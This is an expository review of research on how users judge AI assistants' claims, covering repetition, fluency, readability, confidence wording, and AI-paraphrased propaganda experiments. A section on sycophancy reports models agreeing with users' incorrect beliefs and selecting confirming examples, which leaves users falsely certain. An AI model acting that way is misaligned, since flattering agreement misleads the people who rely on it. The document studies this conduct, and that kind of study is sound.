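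Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. In the lithium example, a second source with independent errors would raise the user's belief from 75% to 96%. Suppose instead that the second source is another assistant, which affirms 95% of the true claims the first assistant affirms and 60% of the false ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and should raise the user's belief only to 83%.

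Checking the web may not provide independent evidence either. Researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University estimate that by mid-2025, AI had written some or all of the text on about 35% of newly published websites (The Decoder, *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*). They also found evidence that the growth of AI text reduces the variety of meaning online (FlowingData, *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated*, 2026). A page that seems to confirm an assistant's claim may therefore contain text from the same model or a similar one.

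### Why one source can pass for many

These shared origins would not mislead people who allowed for them. Weaver and colleagues tested whether people do so when one speaker repeats an opinion. They gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Students who read one comment in favour estimated that 57% of the state's homeowners supported the idea. The estimate was 72% when three people had each made a comment and 66% when one person had made all three. Repetition by one person therefore increased the estimate about three fifths as much as comments from three people did.

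Weaver and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, arguing that an opinion becomes more familiar each time a person hears it, whoever expresses it, and that familiar opinions seem widespread. To test this, they measured how fast 196 students recognised words such as "tree" and "nature" after reading the comments. Students who had read three comments from one person recognised these words faster, relative to neutral words, than students who had read one. Faster students also gave higher estimates of support. But accounting for speed reduced the standardised effect of repetition only from 0.17 to 0.14, so familiarity, as measured here, explains only a small part of the effect.

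In the first experiment of *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 American adults read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how far they themselves agreed that it would keep improving. Everyone read one pessimistic article. Some also read one optimistic article, others read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and others read four that all cited the same expert. Compared with a single optimistic article, four experts raised agreement by 15 points and one expert cited four times raised it by 13. Participants identified the experts at well above chance, so inattention does not explain the result.

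The readers may have had good reason for their answers. Journalists check their sources, so if four of them choose the same expert, that is some evidence that the expert is good. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with student essays that all contained the same facts. The increases were 12 points for independent sources and 11 for a shared one. Students might still have chosen the most convincing source, but they were much less able to check it.

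In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable. Their ratings rose by 20 points when the articles had separate sources and by 14 when they shared one. The difference was not significant, but the comparison involved only 79 people and could easily have missed a moderate effect of sharing a source.

People did discount repetition when the claim was that a bear had appeared on a school campus. Four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while one witness cited four times raised it by only 4. People can easily see that repeating one witness's account adds no new sighting. It is much harder for users to see that several assistants' answers on medicine or economics have a common origin, because they don't know which data and training methods the models share. The economic articles are therefore probably the better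 guide to how users would respond to agreement between assistants.

### Propaganda that AI has paraphrased

To test repetition, Dash and colleagues had ChatGPT reword posts from two disinformation campaigns, one alleging fraud in the 2020 US election and one alleging that elites were exploiting the coronavirus for profit and power. The rewording increased the variety of vocabulary by 44% and left the meaning largely unchanged. The participants, 1,200 American adults who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation, read a set of posts on each topic. For one group, seven of every ten posts repeated a message in identical words. A second group saw paraphrases instead, and a control group saw posts without the repeated message.

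The preregistered hypotheses were that both kinds of repetition would raise belief and perceived consensus. The table shows the differences from the control group, with 95% intervals. Belief is measured on a six-point scale.

| Outcome | AI paraphrases | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus on the campaign's broad claim | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | 1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) |
| Belief in the exact claim | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) |
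| Belief in the broad claim | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) |
| Belief in a related claim | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.26) |

Paraphrases raised perceived consensus, but neither paraphrasing nor copying significantly raised belief. The results do not show that paraphrasing works better than copying, because the two groups differed in perceived consensus by 0.53 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.96 to 2.02). Copying made people less willing to share a post than the control group was, which is a disadvantage for a propagandist, while paraphrasing had no significant effect on sharing.

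Two features of the experiment may have hidden an effect on belief. Participants found the claims implausible, with average ratings below 3 out of 6, and repetition changes few answers about implausible claims. They also did not judge repeated and new claims side by side, the arrangement that produces the effect most reliably.

Paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by 0.30 points more among Republicans than among Democrats (0.01 to 0.60), and perceived consensus by 3.4 points more (0.4 to 6.4). Perceived consensus also rose more among people who knew less about a topic. These analyses were exploratory, and the interval for belief only just excludes zero. Still, the party difference fits the earlier account of plausibility, since Republicans in the control group rated the exact claims at 3.93 and Democrats at 2.01.

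### The user's own claim

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two measurements from 2025. Fanous et al. found sycophantic answers in 58% of medical and mathematical cases. Wang et al. found that models from seven families agreed with users' stated incorrect beliefs 64% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 47% to 95%. Newer models may differ.

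At the average rate, an assistant's agreement is weak evidence that a belief is correct. Even if the assistant agreed with every correct belief, the likelihood ratio of its agreement would be 1 / 0.637, or 1.57. That should raise a user's confidence from 75% to no more than about 82%.

Assistants often support their agreement with examples, and Batista and Griffiths model how these examples affect a user who follows Bayes' rule. The user sees some initial data, forms a hypothesis and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant would draw its next example from the real world, and enough such examples would lead the user to the truth. A sycophantic assistant draws examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, and the user unknowingly treats each one as independent evidence.

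Suppose there are two possible patterns, A and B. If A is true, 80% of examples are red and 20% are blue. If B is true, the shares are reversed. The initial data give A a 60% chance, so 60% of users propose A and 40% propose B. A user who proposes A will typically receive four red examples and one blue one. Each red example multiplies the odds of A by 4 and the blue one divides them by 4, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 96 and the user becomes 99% sure of A. By the same calculation, a user who proposes B typically becomes 98% sure of B.

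Whichever pattern is true, the users' average belief in A stays at 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove in general that the average doesn't change after one example, and they extend the result to further rounds. Across all users, the assistant produces each kind of example exactly as often as the users' initial beliefs predict, so their updates by Bayes' rule cancel out on average. Individual users become almost certain, but the group as a whole learns nothing. The users' only mistake is their assumption about where the examples came from.

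Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 people, who had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people in such tasks guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

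| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

An assistant given no instructions on how to choose had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Participants became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule.

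The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that broke it. The comparison between random sequences and the uninstructed assistant was exploratory, and more people dropped out of the random condition. Counting all of those dropouts as failures would still leave the random condition's discovery rate at about 25%, so dropout cannot explain the gap between these two conditions. The puzzle was abstract and had low stakes, and people may hold firmer views on politics or health.

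Because the new sequences were evidence, and so content rather than style, the experiment shows the effect of selected evidence. An assistant that only restated the user's claim might have a much smaller effect.

### From the laboratory to assistants

None of these experiments varied how often an assistant repeats a claim to people while holding everything else constant. Dash and colleagues used the same high rate of repetition throughout and call for tests of other rates. An audit could easily include such a test.

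Until someone runs that study, the laboratory findings suggest that a claim will probably seem slightly truer to a user who sees it again after some days. They also suggest that several answers that come from the same source will probably look like stronger support than they are.

The findings don't show how large either effect is with an assistant. Laboratory participants read isolated statements they had not asked for, whereas users ask a question and receive reasons with the answer. Users may also trust the assistant enough to accept a claim the first time, so repeating it would raise their belief less. Or they may rely on it so heavily that they never make the kind of judgement that offers protection. Because these differences would have opposite effects, laboratory estimates could be too high or too low.

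Some researchers have run repetition experiments on language models in place of people. Griffin and colleagues gave the same test to 1,000 people and to 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3, and found the same pattern in both. Results for later models vary. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four models a simulated news feed that repeated one statement, then collected ratings on a seven-point scale. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.98 points in Gemma-3-4b, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B, and had no significant effect in GPT-5-nano. In Qwen, it raised importance ratings even more than truth ratings, which suggests a general preference for familiar statements.

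The models also had the whole feed in their input when they gave their ratings, so the experiment could not reproduce how people forget between conversations. Researchers would need to measure how people respond to a repetitive assistant before they could choose the model that best predicts that response.

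## How ease of reading affects judgements of truth

Repetition makes a claim easier to process, but clear print, rhyme, a familiar accent and plain wording can too, even the first time a person meets the claim. If processing fluency is what makes repeated claims seem true, these features should also raise belief, and an assistant that writes smooth prose would gain some credibility from the smoothness alone. The evidence for these effects is much weaker than for repetition, and it varies by feature.

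### From ease to belief

The proposed explanation is that when some feature of a text makes it easy to process, the reader notices the ease but not its cause. The reader then treats the ease as information about the claim and concludes that the claim is probably true.

Schwarz, in *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, argues that people interpret feelings of ease through their own informal theories of how the mind works, so the same feeling can lead to different conclusions. Someone judging a trivia claim may take ease as a sign of truth, while someone reading instructions may take it as a sign that the task is simple. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 40 articles, describes an experiment by Song and Schwarz on instructions. People who read them in an unclear font expected the activity to take more time and skill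 and were less willing to try it.

If this account is right, ease should matter less when people know its source or think it is irrelevant to the question. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, cite two findings that fit. In experiments by Whittlesea, the visual clarity of a word affected judgements about its meaning only after participants heard that visual features were relevant. Bornstein and D'Agostino found that people who realise they have seen something repeatedly discount the effect of that repetition on how much they like it.

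### Visual contrast

In the best-known test, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in colours that stand out on a white background, such as blue and red, and others in fainter colours, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the clear statements true more often than chance would predict, and the faint ones about as often as chance. Because they saw each statement only once, familiarity from an earlier reading can't explain the difference.

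Vogel and colleagues later compared the effects of contrast and repetition in the same experiments. Participants first read 28 trivia statements and rated how interesting they were. They then saw 56 statements (48 in the second experiment) in either high or low contrast. Half of these were paraphrases of the earlier statements, which repeated their meaning but not their appearance. Participants rated either how true a statement was or how pretty it looked, on a scale from 1 to 6. In the first experiment, each of the 264 participants made only one kind of judgement. In the second, 102 participants saw each statement for five seconds and learned only afterwards which judgement to make.

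| Judgement | Gain from repeating the meaning | Gain from high contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, experiment 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Truth, experiment 2 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Appearance, experiment 1 | not significant | 1.00 |
| Appearance, experiment 2 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Higher contrast raised truth ratings, but only about a quarter as much as repetition did. The difference in contrast was large enough for people to notice, since it changed their ratings of the text's appearance by at least a point. The low-contrast text was extremely faint, with a contrast ratio below 1.5, while the high-contrast text was above 4.5, roughly the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend. Text from an assistant normally appears at high contrast, so contrast would hardly vary from one answer to the next.

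In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tested an idea from a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, that ease of reading affects belief most when it is unexpected. If so, a clear statement should seem especially true after a run of faint ones. In two online studies, participants read the clear statements faster, which confirms that contrast made reading easier, but they did not rate them as truer, whether the change in contrast was unexpected or not. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

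These results are compatible if the true effect is around a tenth of a point, because experiments of ordinary size would often miss it. *Processing of veracity cues* notes that there is little research on how perceptual fluency affects judgements of truth, compared with the large literature on repetition.

A related idea is that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully. Alter and co-authors found that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the problems appeared in a hard-to-read font. According to *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, other researchers have had trouble replicating this. There is therefore little reason to expect that making an assistant's answers harder to read would make users more critical.

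### Rhyme and accent

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) tested whether a saying seems more accurate when it rhymes. They compared sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" with non-rhyming versions that keep the meaning, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Each participant saw only one version of each saying, and on average participants judged the rhyming versions more accurate. The difference shrank considerably when the researchers told participants to separate a saying's claim from its poetic quality. This fits the account above, since the instruction drew attention to the source of the ease.

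However, besides making a sentence easier to process, rhyme can make a new saying sound like an old proverb, and people may reasonably give some weight to sayings that have lasted for generations. The experiment also concerned general advice about life, where "accurate" is a looser standard than it is for a date or a drug dose.

A speaker's accent can affect how easily people understand speech, much as contrast affects how easily they read text. In discussing influences on perceptual fluency, Schwarz (2020) cites Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), who found that listeners rated trivia as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent. Later attempts to find this effect have had mixed results. Even a reliable effect would be hard to attribute to fluency, because listeners can also infer from an accent where a speaker comes from, and prejudice could lower their ratings even if they understood the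 speaker easily.

### Which kinds of ease matter

Of the features covered so far, only repetition has a well-established effect on judgements of truth. Schmidt and Heck likewise describe the effect of repetition as very robust and the results for other manipulations, such as contrast, as mixed. Rhyme plausibly affects how people judge a narrow class of sayings. The effect of contrast is small if it exists, and the effect of accent is uncertain.

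Vogel and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that people rely on the kind of ease that seems relevant to the judgement. Truth concerns the meaning of a statement, so people judge it mainly by conceptual fluency, and they use perceptual fluency to judge beauty, which concerns appearance. When only one kind is available, people may use it for either judgement, which would explain why contrast seemed to have a stronger effect in experiments that varied nothing else.

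An experiment by Silva and co-authors, which Vogel and colleagues describe, supports the idea that people can distinguish ease of reading that comes from clear print from ease that comes from repetition. Unkelbach had earlier reversed the effect of repetition by teaching participants that clear print went with false statements. Silva and co-authors taught the same lesson but then varied print contrast and repetition together. Participants distrusted clear print but still rated repeated statements as truer.

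On this view, an assistant's plain wording should matter more than its typeface, because plain wording makes the meaning easier to grasp. But the main evidence that this conceptual fluency affects judgements of truth comes from repetition, which also makes a claim familiar and strengthens links between ideas in memory. A clear sentence read for the first time has neither advantage, so the strong effect of repetition doesn't show that clear writing has a strong effect too.

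### When ease is a valid cue

Trusting ease of reading can help or mislead readers, depending on whether the easy statements they read are true more often than the difficult ones. Reber and Unkelbach used the example of the Great Pyramid to show why true statements can be expected to be fluent more often than false ones.

Suppose that 70% of the statements a person meets are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones feel fluent. Bayes' rule then gives

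P(true | fluent) = (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.78

A statement that does not feel fluent has a 61% chance of being true. Ease is therefore a valid but modest cue in this environment, and a reader who uses it will be right more often about which of two statements to believe.

A reader who accepts whatever feels fluent also needs enough of the statements to be true. If only 30% were true in the example, a fluent statement would have a 39% chance of being true. Fluency would still be evidence for the statement, but the reader should reject it because it would probably be false. The statements also have to resemble those from which the reader learned to link fluency with truth. A reader who learned the link from encyclopedias and applies it to advertising may be badly misled.

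Readers once had another reason to trust fluent text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, point out that polished writing used to take education and editing, so it was an imperfect sign that the author was competent. They draw on the theory of costly signalling, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only if it is hard to fake. A language model can produce a polished falsehood as easily as a polished truth, so readers can no longer use polish to tell competent sources from incompetent ones.

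Suppose the assistant in the example polishes its statements until 95% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones feel fluent. A fluent statement then has a 70% chance of being true, the same as any other statement from that assistant. A reader who still relies on the old link between fluency and truth would estimate the chance at 78%. The size of this error depends on how strong a link the reader has learned, and it would be zero for a reader who never used ease as a cue.

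### Whether people find AI text easier to read

That error can arise only if readers find an assistant's text fluent. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of short passages. One passage in each pair was by a human author, and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same original text. Participants judged the human passage easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. They also tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, even when it was not. Those who learned the right answer after each pair made this mistake less often.

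The participants were mostly university students and graduates, and the passages were only about 100 words long. The model was also allowed to make things up as long as the style fitted, whereas many of the human authors had facts to convey. Some of the difference in readability could therefore come from simpler content. Nobody in the experiment judged whether the passages were true.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts of published papers. Some received the original abstract, and others received one that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same paper. Participants who did not know the source rated the AI abstracts 73.0 out of 100 for readability on average, and the human ones 67.9. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, small enough that many human abstracts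 scored higher than many AI ones.

Readers can find a text clearer even when readability formulas rate it as harder to read. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared fact-checking articles by professionals with articles on the same claims by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B. The models' articles scored as harder to read on two standard formulas based on word and sentence length. Yet when 99 readers compared pairs of articles without knowing that AI had written any of them, about 62% preferred the AI articles for clarity, and similar shares preferred them for completeness and persuasiveness. Readers mentioned the focused presentation, neutral tone and professional appearance. Organisation can evidently make a text feel clear even when its words and sentences are long.

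The comparison may have favoured the models. The professionals' articles averaged 765 words, but Zhou and colleagues used only those between 250 and 400 words to match the AI articles in length. These shorter articles may have been less thorough than the professionals' usual work. The articles also differed in their evidence and arguments, so we can't conclude that the AI articles were judged more persuasive because they were clearer. All three experiments used models that are now old, and the differences may be larger or smaller with current assistants.

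### Readability and authors' confidence

Hazra and colleagues also asked whether readability made the authors more confident. Each author estimated how likely reviewers were to accept the edited abstract, on a slider from 0 to 50, and earned a small bonus if the reviewers accepted it. Authors who had unknowingly started from an AI abstract were 2.3 points more confident than those who had started from a human one.

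Readability seems to explain part of this difference. Each extra point of perceived readability was associated with 0.22 more points of confidence, so the 5.1-point gap in readability corresponds to about 1.1 points of confidence, or half the total difference. When Hazra and colleagues added readability to their statistical model, the effect of AI authorship fell to 1.25 points and was no longer significant. But when they also accounted for gender and education, the effect returned to 2.24 points and was significant again. Readability predicted confidence in both models.

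Readability and confidence are therefore reliably linked, but it is less certain how much of the AI effect this link explains. The direction of the link is also unclear, because Hazra and colleagues did not assign readability at random. An author who thought an abstract was good for some other reason might have rated it as both more readable and more likely to succeed. Authors also rated abstracts as slightly less readable when told that AI had written them, although this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). If the difference is real, readability ratings partly reflect what people think of the source.

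The extra confidence did not come with better results. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones when authors did not know the source, which is not a significant difference.

### Readable translations that lose meaning

Readers can also miss what a smooth text leaves out. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, studied this with 306 people who believed they were testing a translation system. The system appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and back, and participants rated the final English version against the original, which stayed on the screen. The researchers had actually prepared every text. ChatGPT had written an easy-to-read version, and a researcher had revised it to restore missing content.

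The easy versions had lost much of the original. Mao and colleagues measured the overlap between each version and its original by dividing the number of content words found in both texts by the number found in either. For simple stories, the overlap was 0.38 for the easy version and 0.71 for the faithful one. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words, it was 0.14 for the easy version and 0.45 for the faithful one.

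With the simple stories, participants preferred the faithful version by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.92). With the *Meditations*, the difference was 0.02 points (−0.38 to 0.41), even though the faithful version had a similar advantage in overlap. Participants may have struggled to see what was missing from a text they found hard to follow, or they may have noticed but valued the easier wording enough to make up for it. Mao and colleagues did not measure either possibility.

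Readers did not prefer the easy version in either case, so the experiment does not support the idea that readability alone raises perceived quality. It does suggest that readers can fail to penalise lost meaning when the original is difficult. Users who ask an assistant to explain a contract or a medical report are often in this position.

The design limits both conclusions. Mao and colleagues collected data on the easy and faithful versions in separate periods, so participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Each level of difficulty had only two texts, and the simple and complex texts also differed in genre, topic and age. The *Meditations* result might not hold for a modern technical document.

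### Fluent false text

Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers can tell fluent false text from fluent true text. They prepared short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. The false summaries matched the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style but contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B". Eighty-one non-experts each rated one summary per topic from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

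Without any label or other help, participants rated the false summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78. The difference was not significant (p = 0.43). One participant said they judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

The comparison between true and false summaries is weaker than it might seem from the number of participants. Three groups of readers saw different combinations of topic, truth and display. Only one group saw a true summary without help, and it was about quantum computing. The other two groups saw false summaries about silk or matcha. If the groups were equal in size, the comparison is between 27 people and 54. Readers may have found quantum computing harder to believe than silk or matcha. Even ignoring topic, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.7 standard deviations in favour of the false text to 0.25 in favour of the true text, so readers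 may still have had a small ability to tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues kept every summary fluent, so they could not measure how fluency affected belief. A layperson would be unlikely to spot an invented molecule even in clumsy prose. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would need to write a smooth and an awkward version of each true and false summary, with the same claims in both. If smooth wording increased belief in true and false summaries equally, it would not be helping readers tell them apart.

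In another condition, readers were much better at telling true summaries from false ones because a panel beside the text showed how many of its claims had support from sources. True summaries received an average rating of 8.08 and false ones 3.93. The panel was always right, because the researchers set it by hand, and the false summary in this condition was always the one about matcha. When Zhang and colleagues tested an automatic version of the score on 200 answers from a model, it separated true answers from false ones barely better than chance (0.535, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Readers who trusted a panel based on the automatic score as much as these participants trusted theirs would often be misled.

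## How readers judge an assistant's certainty from its words

Readers who can't check a claim can still notice how sure the assistant sounds. They may first use its wording to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and then decide how far to change their own view. Much of what psychologists know about how people make that estimate comes from studies of human advisers and witnesses.

### The confidence heuristic

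In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment confidence also affected how many correct calls they believed each adviser had made. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the underlying assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

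Confidence can make a speaker less credible if the speaker turns out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie showed this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the first experiment, in which 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some uncertainty, and in half of the versions the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the sure witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses of a car accident, one sure and one unsure, and their preference reversed once they learned that both had made a mistake about something else that day.

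MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments in 2008 that people treat confidence as a valid cue only when they have no better information. Once people can see how a speaker's confidence relates to accuracy, they judge the speaker by that relationship.

It can be reasonable to believe a confident speaker more than a hedging one at first, and less after each has made a mistake. Suppose a reader thinks a speaker who always sounds sure is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 95% of the time, or a bluffer, who is right 50% of the time. The speaker's next claim then has about a 73% chance of being right. A second speaker always hedges and is right 60% of the time, so the reader should believe them less. If each then makes one mistake, the chance that the sure speaker is an expert drops from 50% to 9%, and the chance that their next claim is right drops to 54%. The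 hedging speaker stays at 60%, because the reader already expected them to be wrong 40% of the time.

The correction depends on readers noticing the errors. The witnesses' mistakes were obvious, but Price and Stone's students had to judge a series of forecasts and still preferred the overconfident adviser. People often ask an assistant about things they can't check, so they may notice few of its errors and go on trusting its confident tone.

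Some people may rely on the heuristic less than others. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly. These results can both be right, since people who enjoy thinking aren't necessarily reflective, but they give no simple rule for who is less swayed by confidence.

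### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can express uncertainty by saying they are unsure or by giving a forecast that allows for several outcomes. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 people. Some advisers began a sports forecast with "I am not sure". Some forecasts named a winner, while others gave a 57% chance of winning, called one team "more likely" to win, or gave a range for the total score.

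Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind uncertain forecasts. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose forecast was uncertain. The exception was that they disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

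Gaertig and Simmons later tested whether people also follow uncertain advice, in addition to approving of it. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (2023), 17,615 people made predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw another forecast. Some saw only a single number, such as 45 total points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In 11 of the 12 studies, people were at least slightly more likely to prefer the forecast to their own when it included a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

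In ten of these studies the forecast came from a statistical model, so they are closer to the case of an AI assistant than studies of witnesses are. Nobody can know a sports result in advance, so an adviser who gives a 57% chance may seem well informed. But a factual question already has an answer, so an assistant that gives a 57% chance of having the right capital city is admitting that it doesn't know, and readers might react as they do to "I am not sure". Even full certainty seems more credible when the speaker presents it as a fact about the world, judging by the title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024).

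### What "likely" means to different readers

Hedges can inform readers only if readers and the assistant understand them in roughly the same way. Researchers study how people interpret hedges by asking them to give each phrase a probability. The table shows the range that covers the middle half of answers for each phrase in *Perception of Probability Words*, a University of Illinois survey of over 120 people.

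| Phrase | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|
| About even | 50% |
| Probable | 60–75% |
| Likely | 65–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 90–98% |

The average probability people assign to a phrase is fairly stable across studies. For "very likely", it is 84% in a review of health research, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, and 85% in the pooled figures of *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026).

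Individual answers vary far more. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, some people who use avalanche forecasts in Scotland put "likely" below 10% and others put it at 100%. Professional forecasters disagreed too. Ten out of 19 put "likely" at 50% or less, and one thought it meant an avalanche on 8 slopes out of 100. Some answers may be low because even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche is enough to worry a skier.

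In a 1986 experiment cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a common event than a rare one. The paper also reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Several literature reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* report that any one person is more consistent than this, although other studies dispute it.

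The Brier score, for which lower is better, shows how much such differences matter. Suppose an assistant writes "likely" when its answers have a 70% chance of being right. A reader who takes the word to mean 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Reading it as 65% or 75% adds only 0.0025, so differences within the middle half of the survey are almost harmless. Reading it as 50% or 90% adds 0.04, and reading it as 8% adds 0.38. Vague words therefore mainly harm the minority of readers who interpret them unusually, and an average over all readers would hide that harm.

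An official scale could reduce disagreement about what probability words mean, but organisations define the words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. Readers who have not seen a scale may also interpret the words differently from it. In *Verbal probabilities*, which covered seven common phrases, people's interpretations matched US intelligence guidelines almost perfectly for "roughly even chance" but less well for "likely" and "unlikely".

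A model and its readers can also interpret the same words differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models' numbers tended to be higher than people's, with the largest gap for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

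If an assistant used "possible" for answers with a 51% chance of being right, an average reader would trust those answers too little. But a model may not use a word the way it defines it. Petridis and colleagues tested this by asking each model to give a phrase for a number and later to turn the phrase back into a number. Most models were consistent, but a few did no better than chance.

### How readers judge whole answers

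The reasons given in an answer may matter more than a single phrase, so Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 native English speakers in the United States to judge complete answers with explanations. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer to each was correct, without seeing the model's own probabilities. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered the short trivia questions.

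In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the model's default wording. In the second, 179 read explanations that the model wrote when told to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The researchers then worked out how well readers would have judged the answers if the wording had matched the model's confidence. The table compares the results. A lower calibration error is better, and a discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance.

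| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: readers, default wording | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: readers, default wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

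With default wording, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. This discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The calibration gap was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

For GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was only 0.02, even though the model was somewhat underconfident and its readers were often overconfident.

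The researchers' choice of questions may have made readers look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. They picked questions so that low and high model confidence were about equally common, which left GPT-4o mini with 63% right answers, compared with 85% in the larger sample. A reader who expected the usual 85% would have looked overconfident because the questions were unusually hard for the model. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, because PaLM 2 was right about half the time in both the full and selected sets. It also doesn't explain the discrimination gap, since a reader who misjudges overall accuracy can still tell which answers are more likely to be right.

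### Longer explanations

The second experiment also varied the length of the response. Participants saw a long explanation, a short one, or only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, while a bare statement had about 9 words.

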